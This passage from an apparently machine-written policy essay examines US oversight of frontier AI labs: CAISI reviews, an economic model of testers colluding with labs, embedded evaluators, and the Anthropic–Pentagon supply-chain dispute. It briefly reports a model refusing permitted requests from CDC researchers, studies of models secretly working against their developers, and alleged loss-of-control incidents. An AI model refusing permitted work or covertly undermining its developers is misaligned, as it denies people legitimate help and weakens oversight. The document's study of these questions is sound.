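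The public learns almost nothing from either arrangement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in September the White House was still withholding its framework for the reviews, and that neither the government nor the labs have to say whether a review took place. OpenAI's Sam Altman chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model. The first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting either. The labs don't seem to have written the framework themselves, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details on the day officials were due to brief them.

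A lab can legally refuse a review, but the government is a large customer and has other ways to put pressure on it. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that in the summer Anthropic and OpenAI faced threats of export controls, demands for licences, and talks with several agencies that sometimes disagreed. It also names Amazon as the company that reported the weakness behind the June restrictions on Anthropic. Amazon sells its own AI models but is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it is hard to say whether it gained from the restrictions. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed scale for the severity of such weaknesses might have prevented the restrictions.

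When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after similar talks, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Officials can therefore influence a release without taking responsibility for it. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab that thought an agency had misused its model would need another law to sue under.

Access is also of limited use if the centre cannot afford to use it. Axios puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press reported $10 million. Axios also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan.

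The security agencies have more money, but they also have a conflict of interest, because the agencies that review models for dangerous abilities have also been told to obtain the best models for their own use. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum that told them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

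### The price of an overseer's silence

Laffont and Martimort's argument for dividing oversight between bodies built on a model that Laffont had published with Jean Tirole in 1991. In the model, a legislature pays a firm's costs without knowing whether they are low or high, and sends an overseer who sometimes finds proof of which they are. The overseer can hide proof but cannot forge it, so it can lie only by claiming to have found nothing.

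A firm with low costs wants to hide them from the legislature so that it can claim high costs and keep the difference, R. The firm will spend up to R to keep the overseer quiet. If it costs the firm 1 + λ dollars to give the overseer something worth one dollar, the overseer can get at most R/(1 + λ). The legislature can prevent the deal by paying the overseer at least that much for proof that the firm's costs are low. It can also shrink R by offering every firm less generous terms, although this weakens the reward for cutting costs. In the model nobody ends up taking a bribe, but the threat of one still costs the public money, through the overseer's rewards and the weaker incentives to cut costs.

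As a hypothetical example, suppose CAISI finds a flaw that would delay a lab's new model, and hiding the finding is worth $400 million to the lab. The lab can't hand over cash, but it can offer favours such as a later job. If those favours are worth 1 percent of the $400 million to the overseer, the overseer gains $4 million by keeping quiet.

Suppose an overseer receives a favour worth $4 million for staying silent, and exposure would cost it $10 million in lost earnings, fines and reputation. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the expected loss is $1 million, so silence is profitable. It stops being profitable when the chance reaches 40 percent. If nobody has to acknowledge the overseer's tests, the chance is probably far below that.

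If a second, independent overseer tests the same model and has an even chance of finding and reporting the flaw, the first overseer escapes exposure only if the original 10 percent risk doesn't materialise and the second overseer misses the flaw. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent, so the risk of exposure rises to 55 percent and the expected loss to $5.5 million. The lab also has half as much to gain from the first overseer's silence, so the favour falls to $2 million.

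This protection disappears if the lab can win over both overseers. It could offer each $2 million, and both would profit because the risk of exposure would be back at 10 percent. Two overseers who hope for jobs at the same lab therefore provide much less protection than two independent ones. A second overseer also doesn't help much if both use tests the lab helped write, because they will tend to miss the same flaws.

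In this example, Laffont and Tirole's own remedy, a reward that matches the favour, would cost $4 million per finding, or 40 percent of CAISSI's $10 million allocation. A cooling-off period would cost less. If it cut the value of favours from 1 percent to 0.2 percent of the secret's value, even a 10 percent risk of exposure would deter the overseer, who could gain only $800,000. Milder consequences for the lab would also work. If a bad finding led to a short delay for repairs, and hiding it were worth only $50 million, the favour would be worth $500,000.

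In the model, the chance of finding proof is fixed. This is a serious problem for AI, because an AI tester can choose to look less hard. If an overseer runs a weak test and finds nothing, there is no suppressed report for a later investigation to find. Requiring testers to record their planned tests in advance, and to explain any they drop, would leave something to investigate.

### When an agency wants the silence

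The same calculation gives a worse result when a security agency wants the secret kept. Suppose CAISSI's tests show that a new model can break into a common type of network equipment. The centre could tell the manufacturer, which could then repair the equipment. But an intelligence service might prefer to use the weakness against foreign targets, and might value the secret at $400 million, the cost of getting the same access some other way. It can offer the overseer a promotion, support for the centre's budget, or continued access to classified work. Suppose these are again worth $4 million.

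Unlike a lab, the agency can also classify the finding. That might lower the chance of exposure to 5 percent, which cuts the overseer's expected loss from staying silent to $500,000. It also makes telling the public a crime. If prosecution and a ruined career would cost the overseer $10 million, the overseer loses far less by staying silent, so the agency doesn't need to offer any favour.

A second overseer makes no difference without clearance to see the finding. If the second overseer has clearance, an even chance of finding the weakness independently, and a duty to report to someone outside the agency, such as the intelligence committees of Congress, the risk of exposure rises to 52.5 percent and the expected loss to $5.25 million. The first overseer also needs a lawful way to tell those committees, since speaking up would otherwise be a crime.

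The government has sometimes kept such secrets with serious consequences. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals used it in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix by then, but many users had not installed it.

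Keeping a flaw secret can still be the right decision, and since 2017 the government has had a published procedure for deciding. Representatives of several departments weigh a flaw's value to spies against the danger to everyone else. The NSA provides the secretariat, so the procedure isn't fully independent, but Commerce, a civilian department, has a say. Flaws that CAISI discovers while testing a model could routinely go through this procedure. Otherwise, whichever agency learns of a flaw first may decide alone.

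### Evaluators inside the labs

An overseer that tests a finished model learns little about how the lab built it or what went wrong during training. Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. They are outside testers who work inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. Amodei promised on September 12, 2026 to admit them to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

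An outsider with private information had already publicly disagreed with a lab. In May METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR takes no payment for this kind of work, though labs give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

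The labs and evaluators then argued about who would control publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that both labs were still seeking strict control as late as October 5. The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

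Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is close to what Amodei promised. Six METR staff have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They can't see customer data, legal advice or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company can remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a cut went too far.

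UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of evaluator access, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio need Anthropic's permission to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the lab they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

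The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on November 16 are narrower than Altman's pledge. The most detailed account is *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, who welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the pledge.

- Apollo Research, with six people for four months, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports.
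- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

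OpenAI said in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that it will let the four evaluators see model checkpoints, source code and training data as each study requires. That is more than outsiders usually get. But none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which may be what the public most needs to know. In November California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control. Unlike an evaluator, a state that sues a company can ask a court to order the company to hand over records.

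The most troubling term bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but employees often know about a problem long before anyone documents it.

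### What inspectors on site have missed

Other industries have kept overseers on company premises for decades. Their records suggest that access matters less than what happens to a finding afterwards.

Inspectors have the best terms at American nuclear power stations. After a trial in the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed resident inspectors at every plant, usually at least two per site. Its rules require plant owners to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The owner can't choose the inspectors, dismiss them or edit their reports, which the commission publishes. The commission normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

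Even these inspectors can fail, and their presence may not make up for leniency among their superiors. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been on site for years. The commission's headquarters had suspected that such reactors might have cracks, but had let the plant run past the date it first set for an inspection. The commission's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

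Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. The history of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York makes that comparison worrying. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed the danger. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who feared contradicting their superiors, sought consensus and deferred to the banks. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks of their starting the job. The public saw the report only after the commission investigating the crisis obtained it.

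Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her after seven months because she wouldn't. The New York Fed denied this. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. In them, examiners who doubted a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander hardly pressed Goldman about it when they met. The recordings support Beim's picture of a deferential institution and show that the Fed had not entirely changed two years after his report, but they don't prove why it dismissed her.

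An overseer can go further and let the company's own employees do its work. From 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised a unit of Boeing staff to approve much of the company's engineering on the agency's behalf. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. It later made the software more powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

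A House committee found that 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 survey of Boeing employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA had perceived undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve each employee who does this work and made it unlawful to interfere with them. It still let the FAA delegate the work, because the agency had too few specialists to do it all itself. CAISI has the same shortage, so a law that relied on the labs' own tests would probably also risk undue pressure on the employees who run them.

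Embedded evaluators in AI have weaker protection than nuclear inspectors because the lab decides whether to let them in. Garance Burke notes in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and stop using them. There are also few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that keeping up with the paperwork would take most of their time.

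METR is freer to publish than bank examiners, whose findings about individual banks are mostly confidential. METR's staff can tell the public what they think, whereas Segarra had to record her colleagues. A law could let evaluators publish, as METR can, but have an outside body choose them, as the nuclear commission does, and bar a lab from ending their access without that body's consent. A fixed stay of two or three years might suit AI, since six weeks is hardly enough to learn how a lab works and seven years is a long time for evaluators to work beside people who may later hire them.

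### Findings that a company cannot contest

The government can also keep information from a lab. The threshold for the June order's reviews is classified, so the law firm Latham & Watkins says developers should expect to ask the government whether their models meet it. Anthropic said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw that led to the June restrictions.

Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret. A lab that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But secrecy also hides mistakes. Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. There are also no published criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access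 to models, so a company the government leaves out can't tell why.

Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, should check the assessments. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the labs. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would catch technical errors and protect against capture by companies. It would protect less well against capture by agencies, because the Pentagon sponsors most of these centres and would choose which of them did the checking. An assessor sponsored by a civilian department would be better.

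Courts have also required partial disclosure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, for security reasons that the government did not explain to it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company had a constitutional right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property, but did not require the government to reveal anything classified.

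The same minimum would suit AI testing. Before officials restrict a model, they could give the lab a written summary of the unclassified evidence and a few days to reply. If the threat was urgent, they could act first and send the summary afterwards. For classified evidence, the lab could appoint lawyers or engineers with clearances, though a person who depends on an agency for clearance may hesitate to contradict it. It would help if a court or another agency could review any decision to withdraw a clearance.

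Labs can abuse secrecy in the same way. Under OpenAI's June plan for federal law, a lab would write its own safety framework, report on how well it followed that framework, and choose what to remove from the report. Khan notes that the annual audit would check compliance with the framework but not whether the report was complete or the removals justified. Khan suggests that labs file a full confidential copy with a regulator and that someone other than the lab settle disputes over what to remove. That rule would work equally well for classified test results, with a cleared reader outside the agency that classified them.

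### Whistleblowers on both sides

When every official channel fails, the remaining source of information is an employee who speaks up. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure at very little public expense.

In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and the company dropped the terms. California's frontier AI law now forbids large developers to punish employees who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The attorney general is a good recipient for reports because neither the lab nor the president can dismiss him.

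The law protects only certain employees, so a researcher on another team who came across a hidden test result might not qualify. It also probably doesn't cover an outside evaluator's staff who work inside the lab. OpenAI's plan for a federal law includes whistleblower protection, but Khan points out that this protection depends on the term "severe risk", which the plan never defines. Before speaking, employees would have to guess whether the law covered them.

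A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate whistleblowing from ordinary breaches of confidence. In October 2026 the company fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would weaken embedded evaluation whoever is right about the dismissals. An agreement with evaluators could list what employees may tell them and state that nobody will be disciplined for it. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by encouraging its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues.

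Legal protection for government whistleblowers depends on where they work. CAISI's staff are civil servants, and a 1989 law forbids their superiors from punishing them for revealing illegal conduct, serious mismanagement or a danger to public safety. The law covers statements to the press unless the information is classified or a statute requires secrecy, as one does for companies' trade secrets. Employees of the NSA and other intelligence agencies have no general right to go to the press. They can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees.

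Intelligence whistleblowers depend on an independent inspector general. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but Congress did eventually receive it. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following spring, which may make other inspectors general more reluctant to support such complaints.

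Segarra's case shows how narrow legal protection can be even when no classified information is involved. She sued under a law that protects employees of banking regulators who report violations. A federal judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that the conflict-of-interest guidance she had accused Goldman of ignoring was only advisory, and ignoring it therefore broke no law. Much of AI safety currently rests on voluntary frameworks and accords, and a tester who reported that a lab had broken one might lose for the same reason. A statute for AI should therefore protect reports of danger and of broken public commitments as well as reports of crimes.

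Fear of punishment already affects what the public knows about CAISSI. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about its new reporting line to the White House would speak only anonymously, to protect people who still worked there. A tester who believes that someone has altered a finding needs to be able to report it to someone who is cleared to read it and whom neither the lab nor the agency can dismiss. The congressional intelligence committees can receive classified findings, and Congress could give the committees that oversee the Commerce Department the same role for unclassified ones.

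## Limiting what agencies can do with contracts, bans and export controls

The government can influence a lab by buying its models or stopping its purchases, excluding the lab from the government's supply chain, or restricting whom the lab may sell to. These methods are more direct than influence through government staff or secrets. Between February and June 2026, the US government used or threatened all of them against Anthropic.

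### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what happened next, most of it undisputed, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

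The Pentagon used versions of Claude called Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the public versions. Officials could use them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. But Anthropic always prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that act without human control.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a technical judgment that could change as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind. Testing a model can't settle that argument, because it is about what the law should be.

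Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to all Pentagon AI contracts, ordering on January 9, 2026 that each allow any lawful use. That month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, reportedly using Claude. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the dispute reached a crisis after Anthropic raised concerns about an overseas operation, which press reports identified as Maduro's capture. The Pentagon's evidence of these concerns was a comment an Anthropic executive had made to another software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation.

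On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which lets an agency exclude it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

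Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that companies doing business with the military could not have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 2 Hegseth's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote a memo that called Anthropic a hostile party. Hegseth signed a formal determination under two laws on March 3, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

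### The Pentagon's case

A military has to be able to rely on what it buys. If a targeting system runs on Claude and Claude refuses a lawful request during an attack, soldiers may die. Nobody, including its maker, can fully predict what a trained model will refuse, and a buyer can't inspect the model the way it would inspect a rifle. A supplier with strong moral views could also train them into the next version without telling the customer.

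The Pentagon had some evidence for this fear. Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander might then have to wait for the company's approval.

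The problem also affects the Pentagon's suppliers. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael asked on CNBC who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". A missile maker that writes its software with Claude might not know whether the finished product breaks Anthropic's terms.

The most important argument is that Congress and an elected president decide which wars the country fights and which weapons it uses, while Anthropic's executives answer to neither voters nor Congress. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses of it (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

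But much of the evidence turned out to be weak. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Once Anthropic delivers Claude Gov, it cannot change the model, switch it off or see how the Pentagon uses it, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic forbids weapons development, but RedState, which is not hostile to the Pentagon, reports that the company permitted it.

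The same CNBC report said that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Even if the report is right, this is not strong evidence that officials never feared the model, though critics treat it as proof. An army may have to keep using a tool it intends to replace.

The Pentagon's case therefore justifies buying from someone else and removing Claude from any system where a refusal could kill people. It doesn't justify Hegseth's announcement, which would have forbidden a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

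### Two rulings on the same dispute

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to each go to a different court. Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27.

The law in the case before Lin, a military procurement statute, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that it did not apply to a supplier that openly negotiates limits on the use of its product. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and that they had not given the company a hearing beforehand. Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk rose when Anthropic became hostile in the press. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from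 before the dispute became public. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, "maliciously" add unwanted functions, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

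The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". Katsas took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to a report on Anthropic's later petition (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions" but held that its reasons were irrelevant. Henderson thought the general phrase at the end of the list should be read in light of the earlier words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Otherwise, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

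Both readings have some merit. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, which suggests that it chose not to require malice for the others. However, every supplier arranges and controls its own product, so the majority's definition excludes almost nobody. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the ruling, the government could designate that company a supply-chain risk too.

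The two courts' readings of the laws are compatible because the laws are worded differently, but their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Katsas saw no link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of it. Lin concluded that officials were punishing the company for speaking out, because they negotiated with it in private while punishing it in public. The findings differ partly because Lin was also judging the two social media announcements, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only the exclusion under the 2018 act.

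The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic can enforce its limits. Lin found that it can't, because it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Katsas thought it could, by training the model to refuse. Both may be right, since a lab can train a model to refuse recognisable requests but can't tell whether an innocent-looking request is part of a surveillance programme.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could be used against any government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the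 executive in three major cases since 2018. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government "only had to win once". As of late November the court had not ruled on the request, and the exclusion remained in force.

### What each lever could cost

The contract itself gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic, because the company could give up the money on principle without much hardship. The contract's $200 million ceiling was about 1.4 percent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026, or about 0.7 percent a year if spread over two years.

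Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. Defence contractors had begun looking for ways to drop Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. The most dangerous measure was Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, because Amazon and Google sell computing services to the Pentagon and also supply the computing power Anthropic needs to train and run its models.

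However, these are the company's own estimates, made for a lawsuit, and no court has checked them. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month. Katsas observed that Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. In November the company raised $81.3 billion in what Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest stock market listing ever.

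| Lever | What the lab stood to lose | What restrained the government |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | Up to $200 million over two years | Ordinary contract rules |
| Exclusion under the 2018 act | Sales to the Pentagon, and to contractors for Pentagon work | An appeals court, which upheld it |
| Hegseth's ban on all dealings | Every customer, investor or supplier that also works for the military | Lin, who blocked it after 27 days |
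| Defense Production Act | Its say over the terms on which it supplies Claude | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |
| June export letter | All use of its two newest models, since it could not sort users by nationality | Negotiation |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Early sales of one model | OpenAI's willingness to say no |

A stock market listing gives agencies another way to put pressure on a company. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael repeated on television that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. The shares were falling that morning, though it is unclear whether his remarks contributed. Freedom Bunker reports that even Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, thought it was the wrong day to say it.

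### Safety regulation, punishment or both

The Pentagon made the March designation because it objected to Claude having too many restrictions, whereas safety regulators usually restrict products because they are dangerous to the public. The exclusion from military systems was a purchasing decision with a plausible reason, but the ban on all commercial dealings had no such reason and looks like punishment. The courts' rulings roughly match this distinction, although Lin also struck down the formal designation under the military procurement law.

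Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12 letter, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, had more to do with safety, because it followed Amazon's report of a weakness in the models' safeguards. There is still reason to suspect punishment, since Anthropic was suing the government at the time and Lutnick threatened criminal penalties over a flaw that the company said it had heard about only verbally. But officials had also been working with Anthropic on Mythos. The NSA and NASA were using it in April, according to press reports cited by Lin, and in May Michael called it "a separate national security moment". A government that wanted only to hurt the company would be unlikely to have adopted its newest technology that spring. The letter was probably improvised safety regulation, though the threatened penalties were severe given the evidence Anthropic had seen, and nobody has shown that it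 was revenge.

OpenAI's treatment supports this reading. The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed. This was informal safety regulation, not punishment. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI got a request rather than an order, but it had seen what could happen to a lab that refused, so its agreement was only partly voluntary. The request also left no formal decision that OpenAI could have challenged in court.

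### How other labs responded

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, it added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans.

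OpenAI now describes its limits more firmly. In July it said that its contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper these limits cover more than Anthropic's two. The Pentagon most likely accepted them because they refer to existing law and so give OpenAI no say beyond it, and Hegseth had objected to a supplier having that say. Outsiders can't confirm this without the full contract. If the Pentagon changed its own policy on autonomous weapons, a limit tied to that policy might change with it.

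Some of OpenAI's staff objected to the agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics and hardware work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic. Neither the resignation nor the brief is known to have changed a contract.

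xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" clause in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, and Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. By September 11 the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Competition therefore weakened any single lab's limits. If one lab refuses a use, the Pentagon can go to another, and the refusal then protects the public only if every serious supplier makes it too.

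Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely because it is unclear whether the exclusion covers things like accounting software that only indirectly supports military work, according to the National Law Review. Four trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic's petition warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

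Labs could also learn to keep quiet. If Lin is right that Anthropic's refusal became intolerable only once it was public, the safest course for the next company would be to object privately or not at all, and the public would learn less about what the military wants from AI. Anthropic's later success suggests that companies need not stay quiet, since it refused, fought and still completed a record listing. But it had billions in commercial revenue, and a startup that earned most of its income from the Pentagon could not have afforded to refuse.

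### Was it capture?

Anyone who calls this capture by a security agency must show that the Pentagon exceeded its authority, that it acted on purpose, and that Anthropic's policy shifted as a result.

Action and intent are unusually easy to prove here. Hegseth publicly announced a deadline and penalties, and he said his aim was to change Anthropic's safety policy.

Lin held that the ban on all dealings and the designation under the military procurement law were illegal, but a D.C. Circuit panel held that the exclusion under the 2018 act was legal. If the full court reversed the panel, almost nothing Hegseth did to Anthropic in February and March would have had a legal basis.

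The charge of capture fails because Anthropic did not change its policy in response to the ultimatum. It had already dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, as suppliers often do for a large customer, but it kept the two that Hegseth wanted removed. The Pentagon therefore tried and failed to gain control of a lab's safety policy, partly by illegal means, according to one court.

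The case for capture may be stronger at the labs that did not resist, but harder to prove. An accuser would have to show that OpenAI or xAI would have insisted on stricter terms if Hegseth had not threatened Anthropic. OpenAI had been seeking military work since 2024, so it may simply have wanted the contract.

The June letter and the GPT-5.6 request came from civilian officials and had a plausible public purpose. Even together with the March designation, they don't fit the definition well, because no single agency got what it wanted from all three. But in all three cases, officials used a rare, untested or informal power, and the company had to comply or negotiate before anyone independent had looked at the reasons.

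The Pentagon in turn accuses Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. A supplier's contract terms don't amount to capture of an overseer, because the buyer can refuse them. But Hegseth had a point that a private company should not decide how the country uses autonomous weapons, though a defence secretary should not decide it alone through a contract clause either.

### Separating the buyer from the regulator

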